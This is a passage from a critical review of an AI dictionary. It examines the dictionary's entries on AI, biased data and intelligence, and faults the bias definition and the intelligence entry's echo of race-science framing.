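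The definition of AI begins conventionally, as the ability of machines to do tasks "typically associated with human cognitive abilities". It then mentions global supply chains and ends with the claim that AI adopts particular theories of the human and "builds on distinct fantasies of the future". The ending sounds very like Ganesh. The paragraph gives readers a working definition and a reason to distrust it, more compactly than either the *A-Z* or the dictionary's introduction does. The terms also include "kinship", "plant intelligence" and "spiritual intelligence", though there is no entry for "human".

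Asking for an "ethical" definition may have made the dictionary less accurate in places. The entry on biased data usefully separates bias from sampling, measurement and processing, but then calls all data statistically biased because a dataset is "just a sample". Statisticians use "bias" for errors that lean in one direction. A properly random sample will differ from the population by chance without being biased. A reader who misses this distinction may conclude that nothing can be done about bias.

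The entry on intelligence starts with the ability to understand, learn, reason and solve problems, then adds empathy and experience. This makes intelligence something a being has, whereas in the dictionary's introduction it depends on which task people happen to choose. The entry then says that different species, "and indeed, different kinds of humans", have different forms of intelligence. The team clearly meant this generously, but race scientists also claimed that different kinds of humans had different minds, and ranked those kinds. A link to Wynter or Weheliye, whom Ganesh cites in the dictionary, would have warned readers about this history.
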